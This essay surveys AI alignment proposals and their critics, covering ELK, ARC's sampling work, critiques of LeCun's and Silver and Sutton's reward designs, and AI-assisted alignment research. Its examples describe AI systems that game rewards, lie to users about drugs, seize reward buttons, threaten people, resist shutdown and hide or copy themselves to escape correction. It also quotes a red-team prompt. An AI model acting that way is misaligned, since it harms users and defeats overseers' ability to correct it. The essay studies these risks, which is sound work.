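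The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them such facts. The breaker answers that training may find knowledge with far fewer resources than anyone, even with AI help, would need to turn it into explanations. A system that predicts how proteins fold could take far fewer resources to build than one that also explains why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than an ordinary AI, so this counts as a failure too.

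The breaker doesn't always win so clearly. One strategy penalises reporters for using a lot of computation, since looking up the diamond in the predictor's results might take less work than simulating a person. The breaker could only say that simulating a person might take little enough computation on the training examples, and Christiano and colleagues left the idea open for further research.

Both players leave out most of the details. The builder often starts with a rough idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. The builder fills in more only if that proves difficult. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it, and they treat a vague counterexample that nobody can make precise as a warning sign. This is a sensible rule for how much detail a planner owes critics. The builder has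 to supply whatever would settle the current objection and can leave the rest for later.

### The sharp left turn

Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most of the field was not working on the central problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He went through other people's plans in imaginary dialogues, asking whether each plan dealt with this turn, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

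Soares had two main objections to ELK. First, developers correct an AI during training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its score. But the AI's new abilities might come from somewhere else, as most human technology accumulated in culture rather than genes, and developers might then have no easy way to correct what went wrong. Second, the AI's concepts might become unreadable to the reporter. Soares compared this to scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. The scans make sense up to the primates, and then one species invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and would need something to keep it honest through its own left turn. He concluded that the plan was mostly "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

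Soares's imaginary defender of ELK says that the reporter will reveal when the AI starts to contemplate deception. Christiano and colleagues promised less. They limited themselves to plain questions about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, partly to avoid questions about what an AI is trying to do. But Soares's worry about unreadable concepts applies to diamonds as well.

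In a comment under the post, Christiano wrote that a productive approach is to "identify the hardest concrete difficulties we can understand" and work on those. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about which part of the problem is hard, and that this intuition had hardly been tested by experiments or formal reasoning. In his view, talk of a sudden jump in capabilities would become useful once Soares said what the jump looks like, how it differs from gradient descent, and why it would make particular approaches fail.

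He then tried to do some of this himself. He listed four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that gradient descent did not directly give it:

- It might run its own internal search for hypotheses or policies.
- Patterns of thought that gain influence inside it might crowd out the others.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might use new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

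Christiano considered some of these real problems but did not think any of them would make the approach fail. He argued, for example, that an AI that is aligned when it starts to redesign its own thinking will want the redesign to stay aligned, and will work on that problem as future humans would. He asked Soares whether he disagreed about one of the four problems, had a fifth in mind, or expected a problem that nobody could yet write down.

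Some of Christiano's answers were less concrete than others. For internal search, he needed gradient descent to find an aligned search about as easily as an unaligned one. He admitted that this was hard to discuss without a clearer idea of what the alignment scheme would look like, and said only that he saw no reason in principle why meeting this requirement should be hard. This is close to Soares's complaint, because the plan was vague at the point where his objection applied. Christiano also granted that it wouldn't be crazy to find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with.

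### When the hard part is finding the example

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the whole approach. He summarised it, "uncharitably" by his own account, as assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. He thought that researchers who keep seeing similar obstacles in different plans should take the pattern seriously even before they can formalise it. He compared Christiano to someone who claims to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is over. He also worried that people who work only on the failures they can describe will end up with plans that ignore the rest.

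Christiano replied that he wanted several examples of the difficulty, with an explanation of why each one defeats a particular approach, and that "concrete" did not mean "formalized". He would also welcome a general pattern drawn from such examples, but he didn't think the sharp left turn was one, because existing plans already failed for simpler reasons that anyone could describe. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting and relaying messages between two people. A sceptic tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that she should worry about unknown risks. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks. The next commenter in the thread called this "a good reply" and said they "basically buy it".

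Another commenter suggested that Christiano was asking for concrete problems while Soares and Yudkowsky were asking for concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both, and expected them to say that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter, while "pushing all the difficulty into the parts I'm still vague about".

A builder who says that a strategy works in the worst case is claiming that it works in every possible situation. One counterexample refutes that claim, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the players may not have thought of the right situation. A critic who says "this step does not follow" can therefore be right without having an example. If the critic is right, there is some situation in which the assumptions are true and the conclusion is false, but finding it may take years. In the vault example, it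 might depend on physics that nobody knows yet. Christiano answers that researchers can still reason about such cases by supposing that the AI uses some unknown fact and asking whether the strategy would work.

So Soares doesn't need a counterexample to withhold his trust from ELK. But he was also telling people what to work on, and for that his objection has to help them tell a better plan from a worse one. "Capabilities will generalise and alignment won't" doesn't do this until someone says how. The comparison with human culture is a start, because it suggests a test case that a builder can work on, in which an AI learns a great deal between two rounds of training and the reporter has to keep up without any new labels. Soares also wrote that his view did not predict much more advance evidence than people already had. If he is right, worked examples are almost the only way to improve a plan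 before it is too late.

### Trying to match random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved from stories about vaults to mathematics. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a plan to train an AI against a "catastrophe detector", a program that marks each output as catastrophic or not. Developers would need to know how often the AI causes a catastrophe, but if catastrophes are very rare, running the AI on random inputs will almost never produce one. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testing only the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see a catastrophe, but someone who knows how the system is built can estimate the probability of each failure separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

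ARC's "matching sampling principle" generalises this. Let *M* be a type of neural network, θ the numbers that training has set, *c* a randomly chosen question about the network, and *x* a random input. The principle holds that for every *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

- *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² samples;
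- its average squared error is no worse than that of those samples, E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]];
- *G* is "mechanistic".

An earlier version left out *c*, so the explanation could simply contain the right answer and *G* could copy it, much as a program can meet a careless specification for sorting by returning an empty list. Random questions prevent this because a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

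ARC admits that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that an estimator may not assume that the behaviour it hasn't seen resembles the behaviour it has. Suppose that a network takes *n*-bit inputs, that a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, and that the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must put it at 100/2ⁿ unless it has some structural reason to expect more 1s. This rule applies the lesson of the human simulator. But ARC derived the conditions on time and error from ordinary sampling, which already meets them, so everything new in the principle depends on the undefined word. ARC says that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Outsiders can check an algorithm's speed and accuracy, but they still have to rely on ARC's judgement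 of whether it is mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for simple, wide networks with random weights, and shows in theory and in experiments that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. The contest platform AIcrowd notes that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on ARC's estimates, again for random networks.

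The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much less progress on trained networks, which are where the danger lies. ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading the finished code could learn almost nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide their structure in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This is the kind of objection that Christiano had asked Soares for, and researchers can use it to decide what to change.

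Matolcsi (2025) criticized ARC's plan in more detail than Soares did, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, after working on it for more than a year. He gave the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, with no deeper explanation inside the model. If ARC accepts that as a brute fact, he asked, why not also accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to", which could conceal deception? Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from outside, preferring the simplest facts that will do. He called the new answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". Matolcsi's objection came with an example, and Christiano could say how ARC now handles it, though he conceded that separating facts about the data from facts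 about the model still takes real work.

The mathematics still mostly doesn't cover the vault itself. ARC hopes to tell a safe diamond from a faked picture by detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding why it is so difficult.

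Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* he separates two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

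## Plans that depend on an unwritten reward function

Christiano's two bets are about understanding whatever a training process produces. Two proposals by leading AI researchers depend more on what developers tell a system to aim for. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to raise a score. The reward function is the rule that calculates this score from the AI's actions or their results. A cost function is similar, but the AI tries to lower the score. Yann LeCun described a cost function in 2022, and David Silver and Richard Sutton described a reward function in 2025. They described the inputs and outputs but didn't write down the functions. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works full time on this kind of AI, asked for the missing function both times.

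### LeCun's cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched an AI that plans by predicting the results of its actions. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the actor revises the sequence to make the total as low as possible. The AI then carries out the first action or two and starts again.

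The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*), where *IC*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + … + *u*ₖ*IC*ₖ(*s*).

*IC* is the intrinsic cost, which measures the AI's immediate "discomfort". Engineers build it in, and it must not change afterwards. *TC* is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost so that the AI doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. To train the critic, the system takes a stored state from time τ, looks up the intrinsic cost at a slightly later time, τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (*IC*(*s*_τ+δ) − *TC*(*s*_τ))². The critic's standards therefore come from the intrinsic cost.

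LeCun writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", and he suggests what it might include. A robot could have equivalents of pain and hunger, which would measure things like excessive force on its body or a low battery. It could find standing up pleasant, so that it learns to walk, and it could be curious. It could also enjoy human company and praise and find human pain unpleasant. He says the intrinsic cost must not change, or the AI might drift towards bad behaviour. He thinks this approach is much simpler than programming the behaviour itself, because an engineer "merely" has to design an objective.

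LeCun lists several things missing from the proposal and calls the configurator, the module that sets the AI up for each task, "the most mysterious". The list doesn't include the contents of the intrinsic cost. The configurator also sets the weights *u*₁ to *u*ₖ on the terms of the intrinsic cost, so their sum can change even if the terms themselves are immutable. For example, if engineers wrote a perfect term for human pain and nobody could alter it, the configurator could still switch it off by giving it a weight of zero.

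### Byrnes fills in the blanks

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tried to work out what each of LeCun's suggestions would do. Hunger could be a line of code that checks the battery. If the AI realises that people might decide not to recharge it, it has a reason to find a power supply they don't control. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to escape human control. Deleting these three terms wouldn't help much, because the AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a desire to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

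The social terms are supposed to pull the other way. LeCun gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes wrote his own version. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is it in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

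Byrnes looked for a situation that would get a perfect score. In his example, an AI straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until they are delirious and keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. This situation scores 10 on the first four questions and 0 on pain, which is below the minimum on his own scale.

He argued more generally, without predicting this exact outcome, that the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the AI has tried. Because the AI searches for low costs, it will tend to find cases where either of them is wrong. For example, if the network gives good scores to films of happy people, the AI might edit one until some odd texture earns an extremely good score. The AI would then have a reason to watch the film on a loop and to stop anyone from turning it off.

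One commenter correctly objected that LeCun's cost module doesn't take raw video as input. Its input is the state of the world as the other modules represent it. Byrnes replied that this might make the first problem less bad but would make the labelling harder, because people would have to rate internal states that they can't read. He also didn't see how the module could stay fixed while the representations feeding into it changed with learning. This is a real gap, because if the AI's internal code for "a person in pain" changes, a frozen function of that code no longer measures what it used to.

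Byrnes admitted that he was guessing and that LeCun might say he had meant something else, so strictly speaking Byrnes refuted only his own version of the module. Another reply from May 2023, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer the objections.

Byrnes expected people to defend LeCun by saying that an early vision paper leaves every detail for later. He asked them to imagine a plan to engineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about humans. He would want the planners to stop all other work until they had solved that problem. The problem might have no solution, or solving it might take longer than everything else, in which case people would know how to build a powerful, callous AI before they knew how to build a kind one. The second concern applies even if a solution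 exists, and Byrnes thinks one probably does, since human brains also run on something like built-in rewards and people are sometimes nice.

### Silver and Sutton's reward network

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI can't go far beyond human knowledge while people judge its actions before seeing the results, because it can't discover good strategies that the judges don't appreciate (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the AI acts. For example, feedback from people who have eaten a cake should lead to better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

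"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, since no single measurement would let an AI serve every user. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks to "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be the user's exam results. Users can also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

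Write *h* for the record of interactions and φ for the network's adjustable numbers. The proposal then has two levels:

- the agent looks for behaviour that makes *R*_φ(*h*) as high as possible;
- the system adjusts φ to make the user's feedback as good as possible.

Silver and Sutton give what programmers would call a type signature for the reward function, meaning the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it produces. An input-output specification would also have to define which numbers are acceptable for which records, as the sorting specification defines which lists are acceptable. A network that always outputs zero has the right signature, and so does one that rewards the agent for making the user ill, so the signature does not distinguish a good fitness coach from a dangerous one.

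### A fitness coach that cheats

Silver and Sutton don't give a formula for fitness. A simple candidate for one day's reward is:

*r* = steps ÷ 1,000 + 2 × hours of sleep − resting heart rate ÷ 5

Suppose a user starts with 6,000 steps, 6.5 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70, so her reward is 6 + 13 − 14 = 5. After a few months of honest training, she reaches 10,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 60, and the reward rises to 14.

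Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, pointed out that if a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the AI could take it and attach it to a paint shaker. At two counted steps a second for twelve hours, the tracker records 86,400 steps. The AI can put it back on the user's wrist at night, and the reward is 85.4 although nothing about her has changed.

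The obvious fix is to cap the steps counted at 10,000 and the sleep at 8 hours. The paint shaker alone then earns a reward of only 9, but the agent can combine it with drugs. It tells the user that the tracker needs 83 minutes of calibration a day, and that her new pills, a sedative and a drug that slows the heart, are vitamins.

| What happens | Steps recorded | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | First reward | Reward with limits |
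|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coaching | 6,000 | 6.5 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest training | 10,000 | 8 | 60 | 14 | 14 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 86,400 | 6.5 | 70 | 85.4 | 9 |
| Paint shaker and secret drugs | 10,000 | 8 | 55 | 15 | **15** |

User feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the system adds the user's satisfaction rating, from 0 to 10, to the reward. After honest training she is sore and gives it a 6, for a total of 20. After the drugs she feels rested, likes the numbers on her phone and gives it a 9, for a total of 24. She would reject the arrangement if she knew about it, but the reward depends on what she reports. A coach that can intimidate her can earn an even higher reward. Byrnes's examples include an AI that forces the user to exercise forever "on pain of death" and stops her from turning it off.

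A learned network could be much subtler than this formula. It might detect the paint shaker, or process the messages in which the agent lied about the pills. But the plan's safety would then depend on what the network detects and how much it lowers the reward in response, which Silver and Sutton don't specify. Like the Alignment Research Center's two reporters, two reward networks can give the same output in every case that users have rated and different outputs in the next one.

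Byrnes anticipated that Silver and Sutton would point to the two levels. He took the proposal to mean that user feedback, which he pictured as two big buttons marked "good" and "bad", would set weights on perhaps a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. If every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a situation he called "a 100-dimensional snake pit", it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them.

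This goes further than his examples can prove, since they show only that several rewards fail, and he acknowledged that he might have misread the proposal. But he asked Silver and Sutton to "write something down", and offered to show how an AI could score highly on any function they named without doing what they wanted, a failure called specification gaming. Someone who believes that a safe function is achievable could accept this offer with little effort.

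Developers could also have a language model read the record and judge whether the user would approve. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), argues that rewards for this kind of AI are written in code, not natural language. The code can include a model that has learned from people, but the agent then searches for whatever that model scores too highly. He gave a harmless example in the comments under his reply to Silver and Sutton: if developers train a language model hard enough against a learned model of human ratings, without the usual restraint that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, it may end up printing "bean bean bean". He expects a more competent agent to find cleverer tricks.

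### Turbojets

LeCun, Silver and Sutton expect people to improve the objective as they build and use the system. Silver and Sutton write that people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. In their version of the thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips, the reward changes when people show signs of concern, long before the AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another, then change them when someone games the system. They also expect experiments in the physical world to take time, which could slow an AI's self-improvement.

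Byrnes accused Silver and Sutton of treating alignment as a problem they already knew how to solve in outline. That is unfair to what they wrote. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" says that their sketch "may" meet the need, that more research is surely necessary and that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. On a DeepMind podcast, Silver said he didn't want to claim that they had the answers.

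LeCun has been more dismissive. In 2023, TechSpot reported that he had compared asking about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In a talk quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he moved the date back to 1920 and said that AI would become safe through "iterative refinement", like cars and aeroplanes. In TIME's 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*, he argued that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people in it. He said airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering that most people wouldn't understand. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

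The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants a finished safety argument for a machine nobody has designed, but a worse answer to a question about a published design. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he ran one, and anyone who saw his drawings could reasonably have asked what metal would survive the heat in the turbine. LeCun has also published a design, and Byrnes asked about a part that LeCun had labelled in it.

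LeCun also told TIME that he had thought about safety for years and saw a way to achieve it. Engineers would hard-wire objectives so that the system, "by construction", could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought the guardrails wouldn't be so difficult to design, because the task was somewhat like designing laws for people. This is a much stronger claim than "we'll work it out as we go", so it is reasonable to ask what the guardrails are. Laws are also a mixed precedent, since people find loopholes in them. Legislators can close the loopholes because the offenders are rarely more powerful than the state.

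Even with perfect guardrails, the guarantee would cover only what the AI predicts. A planner can reject every plan in which its world model predicts that a car will hit a person. But if the model classifies the person as a shadow, the car complies with the guardrail and still hits them, much as the A320 complied with its braking rules at Warsaw.

LeCun gave some examples in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He listed subservience to humans and empathy, along with simple rules such as "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers could turn the rule about the arm into distances and speeds and test it with dummies. Subservience and empathy are much harder to measure and test this way. Byrnes's heroin drip satisfies one obvious version of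 empathy, and "subservience to humans" leaves open which human the AI should obey when two disagree.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the same kind of planning for science, in which the user specifies a target state and the AI searches for actions that lead there. LeCun's example is a chemical compound with a particular energy for separating hydrogen from oxygen. The plan is convincing in this case because chemists can easily write that target down and measure whether they have hit it.

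### When trial and error stops working

Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. His example is Coast Runners, a computer game in which an AI steered its boat in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. The developers could change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for a while, and to make people a lot of money. It fails once an AI plans well enough to foresee that its developers will change it if they dislike what they see. The AI would plan around this, perhaps by hiding what it is doing or copying itself somewhere they can't reach.

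Silver and Sutton's answer therefore rests on two environment assumptions, that the user's feedback reflects what the agent is really doing and that the agent will not interfere with the feedback or the corrections. Whether a capable agent interferes depends largely on the goals it learned from its reward function. So they rely on correction to make up for the unwritten function, but correction works only if the function is already good enough.

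Sutton asked in a talk why people are worried about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that Sutton was willing to reason about such AIs' algorithms to predict how they would learn, and could reason about their motives in the same way.

LeCun leaves out the details of both the AI's short-term memory and its cost function, but Byrnes objects to the second omission and not the first. If engineers choose a poor memory, the AI forgets things and they try another, but if they choose a bad cost function, a good memory and an accurate world model make the AI better at pursuing the wrong thing. The need for a specification is strongest for LeCun, because he claims his design is safe by construction. Silver and Sutton claimed less, so they can specify less, but they still need to give some reason to expect that the corrections will arrive in time.

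Byrnes has no reward function either. He says nobody has a plan that gives strong reason to think such an AI wouldn't want to kill people, and by December 2025 he was calling for a field of "Reward Function Design". This doesn't weaken his objection, since he wasn't claiming to know how to make the AI safe. He told Silver and Sutton that if they had no plan, they should present their "era of experience" as a threat.

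### A reward that fits on one line

One commenter was more optimistic. Companies also want AI that writes papers and software that really work, the commenter argued, so specification gaming would hold back their products until somebody solved it. Byrnes replied that a company could simply give its owner a reward button. The owner tells the AI to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only when the money is in the bank and the checks are complete. The reward function is:

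*r* = 1 if the owner presses the button, and 0 otherwise.

This is concrete enough that a programmer could implement it in a minute and a stranger could check the output. Byrnes thought it would work well for making money until the AI became able to seize the button or threaten the owner's children. A complete formula therefore answers his objection only if it comes with a reason to think that an AI very good at raising the score would still do what people want.

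Even a reward function that gave the right score in every situation might not be enough. In the systems Byrnes has in mind, the agent chooses plans using something like LeCun's critic, which has learned from past rewards and has to guess about new situations. He compares this to a person whose learned judgement leads them to refuse an addictive drug, even though the brain's built-in reward would score it very highly. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is admirable in a person, but a developer who had written down the right reward function would not want the AI to do the same.

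## AI-assisted alignment research written as input-output tasks

Silver and Sutton wanted a system to learn its reward function as it went along. Proposals to use AI to speed up AI safety research leave more open, because their supporters expect much of the solution to come from that research and so can't describe the solution in advance.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike was then working on alignment at OpenAI, which later published a similar plan. Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for disclosing that plan. In a start-up, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's equivalent is an AI system that is aligned well enough to do useful alignment research. Researchers would use it to align a more capable system, then repeat the process with that system.

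Leike wasn't sure that people could solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, and this plan doesn't require them to. The research system doesn't need access to the open internet. It also doesn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work much faster and try many things at once. A company that can't find enough alignment researchers could buy more computing power instead. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. Somebody has to pick out the best idea, so the plan depends on people recognising good research that they could not have produced. Leike thought that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it.

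Writing AI-assisted alignment research as input-output tasks partly answers Yudkowsky's demand that people say what their system is for. The system's job is alignment research, which takes roughly the ability of a good human researcher. Yudkowsky objects that a system able to do this job is already too dangerous to use, and he compared asking for a safe one to "asking for nonwet water".

### Can people tell good alignment research from bad?

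Commenters on Leike's post argued mostly about evaluation. Wentworth, who had also criticised Christiano's approach to ELK, pointed out that training a system to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer also trains it to produce proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. Wentworth thought evaluation then loses its advantage over generation.

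Christiano replied that how much easier it is to recognise a good answer than to find one depends on the field. The gap is large in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, but small in other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements. He put alignment in the middle. Wentworth answered that good answers are easy to recognise in some fields because people have already found robust definitions of the things they study, and nobody has done this for alignment. But Christiano thought that a good definition is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

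One commenter put made-up numbers on the worry. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. If a system picks one of the promising texts at random, the probability that it works is

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

More careful reviewing reduces the number of texts that look promising, but the commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ of them would still convince Christiano after five years of thought. Selecting harder for texts that look convincing doesn't help, so something else has to steer the system towards the truth.

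Christiano objected that the same count would apply to human researchers, whose proposals are not nearly as bad as it implies. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected this to reverse quickly once the review was long and well-informed critics were pointing out holes. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, so they can trust the process and not only the result. Another commenter added that people make honest mistakes, but nobody has selected their proposals for looking secure while being insecure.

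A third example came from cryptography. A commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good cipher. Even after all that work, nobody could prove that AES was secure. If the guess is roughly right, the claim that evaluation is easier holds only after a field has done most of its work, and alignment is a young field.

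Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good, but he separated two claims. The strong claim is that people will almost never accept a bad proposal. He thought this was probably false, though perhaps not for the first useful systems. Rejecting good proposals matters less, since the system can produce more. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can write them, and he was fairly optimistic about that. He also argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal, human researchers will have trouble getting theirs adopted too.

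Wentworth later narrowed his claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argued that people can't outsource the work of aligning an AI system if even one property they need it to have in order to survive is hard to verify, whether or not most of its properties are. This is a better objection than the general one about Goodhart's law. It also suggests making progress by breaking "alignment research" into pieces and seeing which of them anyone can check.

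### The prize for research tasks

In April 2022, the organisation Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, tried to collect the pieces. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each accepted task. Ought suspected that people who disagreed about automating alignment research might be thinking of different kinds of work, and hoped that concrete tasks would show whether they disagreed at all. An entry needed:

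- a context, which says who would use the system and what they are trying to do;
- an input type, such as a link to a paper;
- an output type, such as a summary of the paper;
- 2 to 20 instances, each consisting of an actual input and the output that the system should ideally produce.

Contributors could also limit the information the system was allowed to use, so that it couldn't look up the answer. A task was good if a system producing outputs about as good as the examples would substantially help the researcher described in the context.

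The 20 examples make this more concrete than the type signature Silver and Sutton gave for their reward network, because they show what a good output looks like. They still leave a lot of room for different ideas of "good".

One entry is the task of writing prompts that make a language model misbehave. The input is a description of a model and the output is a prompt. In one example, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has trained a model to write fiction in which nobody gets injured, and the suggested output is "I aimed my gun at the man and pulled the trigger." Anyone with access to the model can enter this prompt and see whether the man gets hurt in the next sentence. The contributor didn't have to define alignment to write the task, and a reader can check a new answer without asking the contributor.

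Another contributor proposed a tool for people teaching themselves about alignment. Given a paper or the name of a concept, it would list the background knowledge a reader needs. The contributor found writing the instances "really difficult" and wasn't happy with the results, although the task sounds at least as simple as the first one.

For a post about Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among people who worked together, the contributor listed five concepts, including the Shapley value itself and computability. But the contributor had defined the key concepts as roughly the ones that need the most background, and a system that applied this definition literally might return only "computability", which appears in a footnote. The input was also wrong, because what a reader needs to know about a concept depends on how the paper uses it. The system would therefore need the paper as well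 as the concept's name. The contributor also kept wanting to list advanced concepts, although a reader can often follow the idea without understanding all of them.

Writing examples therefore exposed faults in the specification before anyone had built anything. This test takes little effort, so a critic can reasonably ask a planner for two worked examples.

In Ought's own example of a third kind of task, the system proposes new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge and criticises them. The input is ARC's report and a conversation with a researcher. The output counts as useful if some of the ideas are promising enough to work on and some of the criticisms are broadly correct. This description fills in every part of the format, but only an expert on the problem can tell whether an output is acceptable, and experts disagree about which ideas are promising.

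Ought didn't expect systems to do such tasks in one step. It expected people to combine language models in more complicated ways, so it would take failure on the written tasks as only weak evidence against the whole approach. It also described how success on many tasks could matter less than it seems. Suppose that AI can do 70% of alignment research and can't help with the other 30%. Even if the first part takes no time at all, the second takes as long as before, and the whole job goes only

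1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

times faster. If AI speeds up the rest of AI development by more than that, alignment falls further behind. A thousand prize entries from the easy 70% would not change this.

### Nine agents and one number

By 2026 researchers could give whole projects to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model plays the human supervisor and a larger one plays the smarter AI. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to find a way of training the large model on those labels so that it does nearly as well as it would have done with correct ones. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

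PGR = (result with the weak teacher's labels − the teacher's own result) / (result with correct labels − the teacher's own result).

A score of 0 means the large model performs no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not reduce the large model's performance.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23 on a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

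The best method also scored 0.94 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the agents' top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their simple way of getting the model's preferences caused this.

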